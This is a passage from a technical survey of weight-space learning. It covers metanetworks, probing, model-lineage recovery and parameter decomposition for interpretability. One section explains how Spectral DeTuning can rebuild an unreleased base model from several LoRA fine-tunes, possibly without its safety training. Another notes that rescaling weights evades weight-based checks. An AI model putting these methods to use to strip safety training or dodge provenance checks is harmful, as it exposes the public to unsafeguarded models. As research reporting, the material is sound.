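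The memory a metanetwork needs grows with the number of weights in its input. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) converts a Vision Transformer with about 21 million weights into a graph with 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges. A metanetwork with more than one round of updates on this graph did not fit in the graphics processor's 64 gigabytes of memory.

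Their solution is to do only one round on the full graph. They then merge all the nodes of each attention head into one, leaving 208 nodes, and later merge whole layers, leaving 88. Further rounds on these small graphs take very little computation. Skipping the first round and immediately reducing each layer to fixed statistics gives StatNN, so the simplest and most detailed methods belong to the same family.

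### Learned probes

Security researchers who examine an unknown program can inspect its code or run it and watch what it does. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, argue that the second approach deserves more attention for neural networks. They run every network f in the zoo on the same k inputs, called probes, and train a classifier C on the outputs:

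prediction = C(f(p1), f(p2), …, f(pk))

Gradient descent trains the probes along with the classifier. With 128 probes, this simple method beat Neural Graphs on four benchmarks. However, the learned probes were no better than unoptimised synthetic ones. On Fashion-MNIST neural fields, probes at random positions gave 86% accuracy, while learned probes gave 81%.

Kahana and colleagues concluded that the probes were overfitting, so their method, ProbeGen, restricts them. It produces every probe by passing a short learned code through one shared generator, a stack of linear layers with no nonlinear functions between them. Such a stack can express no more than a single linear layer, but training it by gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions. For images, the generator is convolutional, which encourages local patterns among neighbouring pixels. On the CIFAR-10 zoo, ProbeGen needed 3.4 billion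 arithmetic operations for a batch of 64 networks, while Neural Graphs needed 94.6 billion with the same number of probes.

ProbeGen is a borderline case of weight-space learning because its predictor uses a network's outputs rather than its weights. Once trained, ProbeGen could test a commercial model through the model's public interface. Symmetries are not a problem, since all symmetric copies of a network give the same outputs. Like any test of outputs, however, the method misses behaviour that no probe triggers. The weights matter mainly during training, when adjusting the probes requires gradients through every network in the zoo. Unlike ordinary testing, the method doesn't need real images or correct answers.

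The difference between probing a network and reading its weights is especially clear for neural fields. Each probe is a position in the image and the output is the colour at that position, so the probes recover part of the picture and the classifier does ordinary image recognition on it. Kahana and colleagues show that the positions ProbeGen chooses make the digits easy to recognise from fewer than 20% of the pixels.

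### How the methods compare

The table below compares the methods on four benchmarks. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST columns give the accuracy of recognising the image stored in a neural field. The other two columns give τ for predicting a network's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 column uses the 30,000 networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, and the last column uses CIFAR-10 Wild Park, a collection of several thousand small image classifiers with three to five layers. The DWSNets figures come from Navon and colleagues, the figure for neural functional networks from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest from Kahana and colleagues.

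| Method | Runs the network | MNIST fields | Fashion-MNIST fields | CIFAR-10 zoo | Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | no | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| DWSNets | no | 85.7% | 67.1% | – | – |
| Neural functional networks | no | – | – | 0.934 | – |
| Neural Graphs | no | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs, 128 probes | yes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain learned probes, 128 | yes | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
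| ProbeGen, 128 probes | yes | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

On the CIFAR-10 zoo, StatNN already puts about 96% of pairs in the right order and the best method 98%, so there is little left to gain. On Wild Park, StatNN orders 86% of pairs correctly and the best method 97%. Statistics do badly on neural fields because the label depends on the content of one particular image, which has little effect on the average or spread of the weights. An elaborate metanetwork is therefore most useful when the property doesn't show up in these statistics.

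### Larger models

Most of these results concern networks with a few thousand weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built zoos of much larger ones: 8,000 checkpoints of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and 3,640 checkpoints of the 21-million-weight Vision Transformer. A further zoo contains Vision Transformers of many different shapes. For this one, they tested on architectures missing from the training set, with between 2 and 48 million weights. The τ scores for predicting accuracy were:

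| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | Vision Transformer | Unseen transformer architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| Graph metanetwork | 0.900 | 0.744 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| Hierarchical (two levels) | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.940 | 0.863 |

The first round of the hierarchical version shown here needs less computation. It updates each weight from the averages of its row, its column and its whole matrix, much like the equivariant layer above. The hierarchical version has a clear advantage when training data is scarce or the networks are large.

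StatNN beat the ordinary graph metanetwork on both transformer zoos, but the hierarchical version did better than both. The hierarchical version used the same weights as the ordinary one, which suggests that the individual weights held useful information beyond what StatNN used. Memory limits restricted the ordinary version to a single round of updates on the 21-million-weight models, which left it little chance to combine information from distant layers.

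Statistics also did well at predicting robustness, which the team measured as the error on images with damage such as added noise or blur. With a tenth of the ResNet training data, StatNN had the highest τ, 0.847. SANE, the weight autoencoder from *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024), reached only 0.633 for accuracy on the full ResNet zoo. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to its training set, which was about five times smaller than the one SANE originally had. They see room for improvement on models with billions of weights, the size of current language models.

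### Function or training recipe

A metanetwork might predict accuracy well by detecting how a network was trained, without learning anything about what the network computes. Accuracy depends heavily on training, and Eilertsen and colleagues showed that weights carry clear traces of the training settings. For example, the metanetwork might use the size of the weights to identify networks that were trained with good settings.

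A predictor could estimate accuracy well just by inferring a network's training hyperparameters from its weights. In Unterthiner and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 networks, the hyperparameters alone explained 93.4% of the variation in accuracy, while layer statistics of the weights explained 98.4%. The weights therefore contain information about accuracy beyond the hyperparameters. Adding the hyperparameters to the raw weights raised R² only from 0.970 to 0.979, which suggests that the weights already reveal most of what the hyperparameters would.

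A more direct test is to break a network while keeping its weight statistics the same. Unterthiner and colleagues did this by shuffling the parameters within each convolutional layer, which would normally ruin a trained network. The accuracy predicted from the raw weights changed by less than 5 percentage points on average, so even a predictor with access to the exact arrangement of the weights may make little use of it.

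Atkinson ran a similar test to predict which class a network had been trained to recognise. He took a small pretrained image classifier and retrained its last 400,000 weights to recognise one of the thousand classes in ImageNet, and repeated this 60,000 times with randomly chosen classes. A metanetwork with 400 million weights, trained on these networks and on copies with reordered units, predicted the right class 71% of the time. Atkinson then reordered the units of some test networks without moving their connections to match, which scrambles what a network does but hardly affects the statistics of its layers. The metanetwork's accuracy fell as he scrambled more layers, which suggests that it relied partly on the networks' behaviour. But with one layer scrambled it was still far more accurate than chance, so it apparently used the statistics too.

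The opposite test changes a network's weight statistics but not its function, using the rescaling symmetry of relu networks. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) reports that the scores of StatNN and of a neural functional network dropped significantly as the rescaling grew more extreme. The paper's own metanetwork is designed to respect this symmetry as well as the reordering of neurons. *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks* (2024) reports a successor that is similarly robust and more accurate. Anyone who publishes a model could rescale it without changing its outputs, so a check that relies on the size of the weights would be easy to evade.

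Unterthiner and colleagues multiplied all of a network's parameters by the same number c and found that their predictions of its accuracy stayed the same when c was above 1. But this scaling is guaranteed to preserve accuracy only if the network has no biases, and their networks do. With one hidden layer, the part of the output that depends on the input is multiplied by c², while the final bias is multiplied only by c, so the predicted class can change.

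Reordering and rescaling don't affect probes, but probes allow a shortcut of their own. Kahana and colleagues noticed that accurate networks gave sharper predictions on the probes, with most of the probability on one class. A classifier given only the entropy of each output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, reached a τ of 0.877 on Wild Park, compared with 0.817 for Neural Graphs without probes. Confidence is a real feature of a network's behaviour, but a confidently wrong network would presumably mislead such a classifier.

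### Networks unlike those in the zoo

Shortcuts matter most when a predictor is applied to a network from outside its zoo. Unterthiner and colleagues trained a predictor on their small CIFAR-10 networks and applied it, without adjustment, to 216 much larger ResNets. It used only the 14 statistics of the final layer, which are available for any architecture. For the three ResNet widths, τ between predicted and test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. These rankings are better than chance, but a τ of 0.28 means that more than a third of pairs are in the wrong order.

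For the widest ResNets, the predictions matched accuracy on the training images better than accuracy on the test images, with a τ of 0.50 against 0.32. In the small networks these two accuracies were almost the same, so predicting one was nearly equivalent to predicting the other. Large networks can memorise their training data, which raises their training accuracy above their test accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that the predictor had learned to estimate training accuracy all along.

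The transformer results of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues are more encouraging, with a τ of 0.863 on unseen architectures, but those architectures were similar in general type and size to the ones used in training. Probes are more restricted because they require inputs and outputs to have the same meaning in every network, which rules out a collection of classifiers that each distinguish different classes.

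Even a small change in the task can be difficult for a metanetwork. Atkinson trained a few networks to recognise two ImageNet classes instead of one and gave them to his metanetwork. Its top two guesses included at least one of the two classes for 29% of the networks, compared with 0.4% for random guessing, but included both for only 1.4%. Its top hundred guesses included both classes for 46% of the networks.

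## Finding a model's relatives among public models

The metanetworks in the previous section learned from zoos whose makers knew how they had trained each network. Public models rarely come with such records. Hugging Face asks people who upload a model to describe it on a page called a model card, but many don't. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, analysed over 800,000 models on the site. About 36% had no card, and about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. From a manual check of 500 of the remaining cards, they estimated that fewer than half named the model's direct parent.

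A model's lineage is the models it came from and what people did to the weights at each step. They may have fine-tuned one model, merged several by combining their weights, or compressed one. Two common kinds of compression are quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, and pruning, which sets many weights to zero. Lineage matters because a model can inherit its ancestors' biases and licence terms, and traces of their training data.

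If every model has one parent, a base model and its descendants form a tree with the base model at its root. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) found that 20 trees contained half of about 250,000 Hugging Face models with known origins.

### Distances between relatives

Distance in weight space measures shared history better than shared behaviour, as the four-weight network shows. One step of fine-tuning changed the network's function but moved its weights a straight-line distance of only about 0.18, from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (1.16, −1, 2.08, 3). Swapping the hidden units of the original network leaves its function unchanged but moves the original weights about 3.16, to (−1, 1, 3, 2).

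For large models, Horwitz and colleagues measure the straight-line distance between matching layers and average it over the layers. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-child steps between two models.

For LoRA fine-tuning, they use the rank of the weight difference instead. The rank of a matrix is the smallest r for which it is the product of a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows, as in LoRA. A child made with a rank-8 adapter differs from its parent by a matrix of rank at most 8. If its sibling has a rank-16 adapter, the two siblings can differ by a matrix of rank up to 24. A low rank therefore suggests that one model was fine-tuned directly from the other.

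### Telling parent from child

The distance from parent to child equals the distance from child to parent, so finding the direction requires another clue. Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by outliers. If μ is the mean of a layer's weights w, then

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

The six weights (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) have a kurtosis of 1. Changing them to (−3, −1, −1, 1, 1, 3) raises it to about 2.06. The team adds up the kurtosis of a model's layers and finds that the total tends to rise during broad pretraining and fall during fine-tuning on a narrow task. They suggest, only as an intuition, that varied data requires more varied weights. The pattern did not hold when the learning rate was so high that fine-tuning failed.

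The MoTHer method first groups models into trees by distance. Within each group, it gives every possible parent-child link a score equal to the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if kurtosis changes in the wrong direction from parent to child. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total score. The user has to specify whether each model came from broad or narrow training, since this determines whether kurtosis should rise or fall.

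MoTHer was tested on four collections of 105 Vision Transformers. Each collection had five trees with different base models but the same architecture. A link counted as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right.

| Type of fine-tuning | Correct links |
|---|---|
| LoRA, varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA, one fixed rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| Mixture of LoRA and full | 83% |

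The paper's text reports a score of 90% for the mixture and for each of its five trees. In every collection, the method sorted every model into the right tree, though it was given the number of trees in advance. It did less well on a deeper tree of 121 models, where it got 79% of links correct.

Compression only slightly reduced the accuracy of tracing ancestry. In a separate collection, pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 89% to 85%, and quantising half the models lowered it by less than one percentage point. The team also averaged pairs of base models and fine-tuned the results. They identified both parents of every merged model by comparing the directions of the weight vectors.

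### An atlas of public models

These collections were much tidier than a public repository. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) tried MoTHer on three families from Hugging Face, where it recovered 33% of links for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 19% for Llama-3.2-1B and 51% for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator. One problem is that real repositories contain exact and quantised copies of a model, which are almost as close to the model's children as the model itself. Another is that merged models have several parents, so the family is not a tree.

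The team wrote rules for these patterns. Of the quantised models, 99.41% had no children, so the new method doesn't consider them as parents. It uses upload dates instead of kurtosis to tell parent from child, because the parent appeared first in 99.73% of documented pairs. It also tries to separate successive checkpoints from one training run, which form a chain, from sibling models trained with different settings. Accuracy rose to 79%, 80% and 85% for the three families. Without the rule about quantised models, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 37%.

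This improvement relies partly on information outside the weights. The method also accepts the parents listed on a merged model's card instead of inferring them. Using such information is sensible for mapping a repository, but less so for settling a dispute, because one side may have uploaded a copy first or written a false card.

The proposed atlas is a graph in which each model is a node and each fine-tuning, merge or compression is an arrow. Horwitz and colleagues drew a first version with about 63,000 documented models. Across a larger set, over 96% of vision models were one step from their base model, compared with 55% of language models. Language models were about 35 times as likely as vision models to be merged.

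Documentation was poor in other ways too. Fewer than 15% of models on the site had a reported accuracy, and 8% had licence details. Tens of thousands of models are trained on ImageNet, which includes peacocks, but a search for "peacock" returned fewer than 100 models.

An atlas could fill some of these gaps with information from a model's relatives. Among 17,500 relatives of the language model Mistral-7B, only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest scored relatives predicted its own score with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. Guessing a model's licence from its siblings was right 85% of the time, compared with 49% for always guessing the most common licence. The team acknowledges that stricter documentation rules could fill many of the gaps, but argues that they would not help with models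 already online.

### Recovering a base model that was never released

Several relatives together can reveal more than their family tree. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) show how to reconstruct an unpublished base model from several of its LoRA fine-tunes. They assume that the developer has added each adapter into the weights, so an outsider sees only the sums

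W₁ = W + M₁, W₂ = W + M₂, …, Wₙ = W + Mₙ

where W is a weight matrix of the base model and each M is a low-rank update. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, starts by taking the average of the fine-tuned matrices as its guess for W. It subtracts this guess from each fine-tuned matrix and keeps the best low-rank approximation of the difference as an estimate of that model's update. It then subtracts the estimated updates from the fine-tuned matrices, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats.

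Suppose the base matrix is 3 by 3 and contains only zeros, and three rank-1 fine-tunes each add 3 to a different diagonal entry. Their average, which is the first guess at the base matrix, has 1 in every diagonal entry. Subtracting this average from the first fine-tune leaves 2, −1 and −1 on the diagonal, and the best rank-1 approximation keeps only the 2. Subtracting that 2 from the first fine-tune leaves 1, 0 and 0. After the same steps for the other two fine-tunes, the new average has 1/3 in each diagonal entry. The next round gives 1/9, so the guess approaches the true base matrix.

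The team tested the method on models whose base weights were public, so they could check the recovered weights. They used five fine-tunes of a Vision Transformer, five public fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and eight or twelve of Mistral-7B, depending on the type of fine-tuning. For the Mistral models fine-tuned to favour higher-rated answers, the typical squared error per weight was about 10⁻²², compared with 10⁻¹¹ for simple averaging. The recovered models behaved almost exactly like the originals. The method needs no data or forward passes, and it recovered Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

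A developer might train a language model, fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests, and publish only the safer versions. If the developer makes several versions with separate LoRA updates, outsiders may be able to recover the model without its safety training. This kind of recovery finds whatever the versions have in common, so if the developer applies one safety update first and builds every version on top of it, the recovered weights should still include that update.

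The attack also requires several fine-tunes and does not work on models whose developers changed all the weights freely. In early 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models whose developers had used LoRA for safety training in this way. They also knew of no defence, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Searching by content

Shared ancestry also makes it easier to predict what a model can do, which usually matters more to someone looking for a model than where it came from. Horwitz and colleagues trained 500 small image classifiers from one lightly pretrained network and another 500 from separate random starting points. Each learned 25 classes out of a possible 50. A linear metanetwork then predicted which classes each network had learned. It was right 84.4% of the time for the networks with a shared start and 50.2% for the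 others, where guessing gives 50%. Adding models from other trees to the metanetwork's training data made its predictions for the first tree worse.

The method, ProbeX, therefore trains a separate metanetwork for each tree. ProbeGen, described earlier, sends learned inputs through a whole network, while ProbeX multiplies learned vectors by the weights of a single hidden layer, and a small network turns the results into a prediction. ProbeX is practical for models with hundreds of millions of weights and trains in under ten minutes, but the training must be repeated for every new tree.

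The team built a dataset of 14,000 models to test ProbeX. Of these, 4,000 were image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100. ProbeX identified whether a class was in the training data with 71% to 89% accuracy, depending on the tree. The other 10,000 were LoRA fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion, each trained on five to ten images of one ImageNet class. For these, ProbeX learned to match weights with text embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, so a user can search for a model by typing a description. ProbeX chose the right class for 89.8% of models when there were 30 classes it had not seen in training, and for 50.5% when there were 150. For the image classifiers, the text search did not extend to unseen classes.

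Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, explain why a shared start helps. If two models have weights W + D₁ and W + D₂, the base weights W cancel when we compare them, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. Their DSProbe subtracts W before probing, and R-DSProbe learns what to subtract. They report these accuracies on the same dataset:

| Method | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO | Stable Diffusion, unseen classes |
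|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX, enlarged | 89.9% | 89.2% | 77.0% | 69.9% | 52.8% |
| MVProbe | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% | 97.1% |
| DSProbe | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% | – |
| R-DSProbe | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% | 98.5% |

The last column shows the variant with a thousand classes, where most of the gain came from MVProbe, an earlier method that also probes how a matrix's rows and columns relate to each other. DSProbe has no separate score in that column because it is identical to MVProbe when the input is a LoRA update.

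*WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, July 2026) lets a user search for models with sample images instead of words. It trains one encoder for weights, based on SANE, and another for datasets. Training pulls each network's code towards the code of its own training data and away from the codes of other datasets. The paper uses two model zoos, one with 10,000 checkpoints of small convolutional networks trained on 20 image datasets and the other with 1,000 ResNet-18 checkpoints trained on ten.

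For datasets used in training, WeightCLIP's top search result was a network trained on the right dataset 95% of the time. The figure was 90% for TANS, an earlier search method, and 10% for WeightCLIP without the alignment step. Six unseen datasets were harder. The ResNet-18 models WeightCLIP retrieved for them averaged 26.3% accuracy on the new task before fine-tuning, about the same as 25.8% for TANS. After one epoch (one pass through the new training data), they reached 55.6%, compared with 43.2% for TANS.

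WeightCLIP can also generate a network from a dataset's code. These networks averaged up to 31.5% accuracy before fine-tuning, so they are better as starting points than as finished models. After ten epochs, the better of WeightCLIP's two versions reached 95.0% on a COVID-19 image dataset, compared with 81.7% for training from scratch. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the results were 70.5% and 68.1%. Asefaw and colleagues have tested the method only on image classifiers, with one architecture at a time.

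### Distillation and independent training

In distillation, a developer trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. This can be done without copying any weights. A student of the four-weight network might end up with weights (−2, 2, 1.5, 1), which compute exactly the same function but are about 4.7 away from the teacher's. If the student starts as a copy of some other public model, a lineage method should find that model and miss the teacher. Horwitz and colleagues list distillation as an open problem and did not test it. Comparing the student's outputs with the teacher's seems a more promising way to detect distillation.

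Two networks trained independently on the same data may behave alike, but Horwitz and colleagues expect their weights to be far apart because their hidden units end up in different orders. Lineage methods should therefore treat them as unrelated, which is correct for checking whether one developer copied another's weights. But it also means that the distance between weights cannot show that two models learned from the same data.

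Close weights are much better evidence that a model was copied than distant weights are that it was trained independently, because someone could disguise a stolen model by reordering its hidden units. Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching could probably undo a simple reordering, but it also brings some independently trained networks closer together. An investigator would therefore have to check how close unrelated models become after the same matching.

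## Splitting one network's weights into mechanisms

Comparing whole networks can show where a model came from, and sometimes what data it learned from, but not how it turns inputs into outputs. To explain that, researchers try to divide a network into parts, called mechanisms, that they can study separately. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

A network often has more things to represent than it has hidden units, so it represents them with overlapping combinations of units, which is known as superposition. A single unit and its weights then take part in several unrelated computations, which makes single units a poor choice of mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, accept that a unit-by-unit description would be accurate, but consider it needlessly long and a poor match for the network's underlying structure. They argue that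 if a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in many units across several layers, a single vector in weight space would still correspond to that fact.

### A network with three known parts

A small network can show what such a division should look like. It receives three numbers and has to return them unchanged, but it has only two hidden units:

output = relu(Wᵀ·W·x)

The matrix W has two rows and three columns. Suppose its columns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Multiplying the input (1, 0, 0) by W gives the first column, (1, 0). Multiplying that by Wᵀ gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and relu sets the negative numbers to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0). The network reproduces the second and third numbers equally well, as long as only one of the three is non-zero at a time.

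The natural parts of this network are the three columns of W. For the input (1, 0, 0), setting the second and third columns to zero doesn't change the output. We can therefore write W as Z1 + Z2 + Z3, where each Z keeps one column and has zeros everywhere else.

### Singular value decomposition

The simplest general way to split a weight matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as

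W = s1·u1·v1ᵀ + s2·u2·v2ᵀ + …

Each term links an input direction v to an output direction u, and the singular value s gives the strength of the link. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. SVD works on any matrix and needs no data or forward passes. In a language model, we can compare an output direction with the vector for each word to see which words that direction makes more likely.

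The strongest of these directions carry information. Weight matching mainly lines up these directions when it aligns two separately trained networks. Researchers also use them to study weight differences, as a later section explains.

However, SVD can't find the three columns of the small network because, as Braun and colleagues point out, the number of terms is limited by the smaller dimension of the matrix, which is two. One valid SVD of W separates its two rows. For the input (0, 1, 0), the top row alone gives (0, 0.25, 0.25) and the bottom row alone gives (0, 0.75, 0), so the right answer requires both terms. The two terms also have the same strength, about 1.22, so many other perpendicular pairs would be equally valid.

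Another limitation is that SVD is applied to each matrix in isolation, so a direction can have a large singular value even if no real input lies along it or later layers cancel its effect.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues allow more parts than SVD does, and choose them by their effect on the network's behaviour. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the complete set of weights θ as a sum of components P1, P2, …, PC. Each component has as many numbers as the whole network. Gradient descent adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

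faithfulness = average over all weights of (θ − (P1 + … + PC))²

minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

simplicity = sum over active components c, layers l and singular values m of |λ(c,l,m)|^p

The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the original weights. For the minimality loss, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on an input x. It adds up the k components with the highest estimates to get κ(x), then runs the network f on x with κ(x) as its weights. D is the difference between this output and the original network's output.

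In the simplicity loss, λ(c,l,m) is the m-th singular value of component c in layer l, and p is between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, the loss is 1 for a matrix with one singular value of 1, and about 1.41 for a matrix with two singular values of 0.5. The loss therefore favours components that use few directions.

In the triangle network, the three columns do well on all three losses. They add up to W, one of them is enough for each input, and each has only one nonzero singular value, which is 1. A single component equal to W would also reproduce every output, but its simplicity loss would be about 2.21 instead of 1. The two SVD terms are simple and add up to W, but neither is enough on its own for the input (0, 1, 0).

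Braun and colleagues trained larger networks of this type, one with five inputs and two hidden units and another with 40 inputs and ten hidden units. APD recovered the direction of each column almost perfectly, but made the columns 6% to 11% too short. The team then trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units, so that each function had to share units with others. APD found a component for each function. When the team removed half the components at random but kept the ones responsible for the current input, the output usually changed little. However, some components also computed part of a second function.

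These results took extensive tuning. The user has to choose k, the number of active components, and nobody knows the right value for a real network. The method also needs a lot of memory. Splitting a network with a million weights into a thousand components would require storing a billion numbers.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed the need to choose k and reduced the memory required. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of the form U·Vᵀ, where U and V are vectors, the same form as a LoRA adapter with r = 1. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, and subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into larger components.

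Instead of ranking subcomponents by gradients, SPD tests whether the network can do without them. A small neural network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always stays at full strength, while a removable one can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. The complete loss is

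faithfulness + β1·(output error) + β2·(output error, one layer at a time) + β3·(sum of all g^p)

The output error is the difference D between the outputs of the original network and the randomly reduced one. The third term measures the same error when only one layer is reduced, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes the importance values towards zero, and p can be any positive number. The coefficients β1, β2 and β3 balance these aims.

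For the input (1, 0, 0) in the triangle network, the correct importance values are 1, 0 and 0. If the random multipliers are 1, 0.4 and 0.7, the output is still (1, 0, 0). If the predictor wrongly gave the first column an importance of 0 and that column's multiplier were 0.3, the first output would fall to 0.09, because the network uses W twice. Training to reduce the output error would then raise that importance value.

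SPD recovered the known columns more accurately than APD. In the table below, a direction match of 1 means the recovered columns point in exactly the right direction, and a length ratio of 1 means they have the right length.

| Toy network | Direction match, APD | Direction match, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
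| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

SPD also worked on a network that spread its computations over three layers, where APD had performed poorly. But its results still depend on β3. In the network with 100 functions, setting β3 too low made many subcomponents active for a single function, while setting it too high pushed the importance of essential subcomponents well below 1 and increased the output error. Researchers can recognise these errors in a toy network because they already know the correct answer.

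### From toy networks to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text. The same word can matter in one part of a sentence and not in another, so their importance predictor takes the surrounding words into account. They tested the method on a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and output the token (a word or piece of a word) that came after it. The first layer adds information to the token after the marker, indicating that it follows the marker. The second layer uses this information to locate that token from a marker at the end of the sequence and copy it.

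SPD recovered both steps, using one subcomponent in each matrix except the second layer's value matrix, where it used 11. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. SPD also matched the model's outputs with fewer pieces than an SVD-based approximation did.

They then applied the method to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, but used only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first layer were specific to Kobe Bryant and one to Tiger Woods. Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the prediction for the other athlete. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the association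 from athlete to sport but not from sport to athlete.

The largest language model that researchers have decomposed as a whole with a method from this family is a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which is smaller than GPT-2. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained it for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and decomposed all of its matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Their method, VPD, makes two main changes to SPD. In addition to trying random reductions, it searches for the combination of reductions that damages the output most. It also penalises subcomponents that are active too often, because some SPD-style subcomponents had combined two unrelated jobs.

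The team gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents, of which it used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important for any one token. Many had a recognisable role. One in the second layer was active on "and", "or" and "but", and another on "it". A pair in the second layer directed attention to recent tokens through several attention heads at once, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism. A later section covers language models that try to recognise attention circuits from raw weights.

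When the model used only the important subcomponents, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With all the subcomponents switched on, the loss was 2.72, so the decomposition lost very little of the original weights. Most of the increase came from leaving out subcomponents that VPD had classed as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that was important when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and changed its output vector to make the model more likely to write "o" after a colon. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects in the nearby text but more elsewhere. They chose this task because it looked easy, and they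 describe the experiment as very preliminary.

Opinions differ on how soon the method will work on larger models. In their LessWrong announcement of VPD, the team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In the paper, they are more cautious and expect new problems to appear as models grow. A personal blog post, *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), claims a full VPD run on a model with 13 billion weights, but one blog post is weak evidence for such a large jump in size.

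### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A more common way to split up a network is to decompose its activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations at one layer. Adding up a few of these directions approximately reproduces the layer's activations on any input. In the triangle network, the hidden activations for the three inputs are the three columns of W, so a sparse autoencoder should find the same directions as parameter decomposition.

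The two approaches differ when a layer does something simple to complicated data. Suppose a layer passes two numbers on unchanged. A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary can keep dividing the possible activations into narrower categories, even though the layer is no more complicated. Researchers call this feature splitting. SPD cannot split the layer into many narrow pieces in this way, because unneeded subcomponents may be switched on at any time and the extra ones would make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a layer like this into the network with five inputs, SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for it.

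The 2026 paper tested this on the language model. For comparison, the team trained transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When the transcoders' dictionary was made eight times larger, the number of directions in use grew almost in proportion, whereas VPD still used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents when eight times as many were available.

They also measured what share of the directions in a small dictionary matched more than one direction in a larger one. It was 57% for one type of transcoder but only 2.7% for VPD. The 2.7% may overstate VPD's advantage, because separate VPD runs agree so poorly that many subcomponents may have no match at all.

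VPD reproduced the model's outputs better than ordinary transcoders that used a similar number of active pieces. Part of this advantage came from training, since VPD learns to match the final output and ordinary transcoders learn to match each layer. Transcoders also trained on the final output did better than VPD under their training conditions, but their error became 3 to 20 times larger when those conditions changed, for example when each transcoder received the original activations instead of those produced by earlier transcoders. VPD's error stayed roughly the same. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's mistakes instead of copying what each layer does.

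### The argument for looking in the weights

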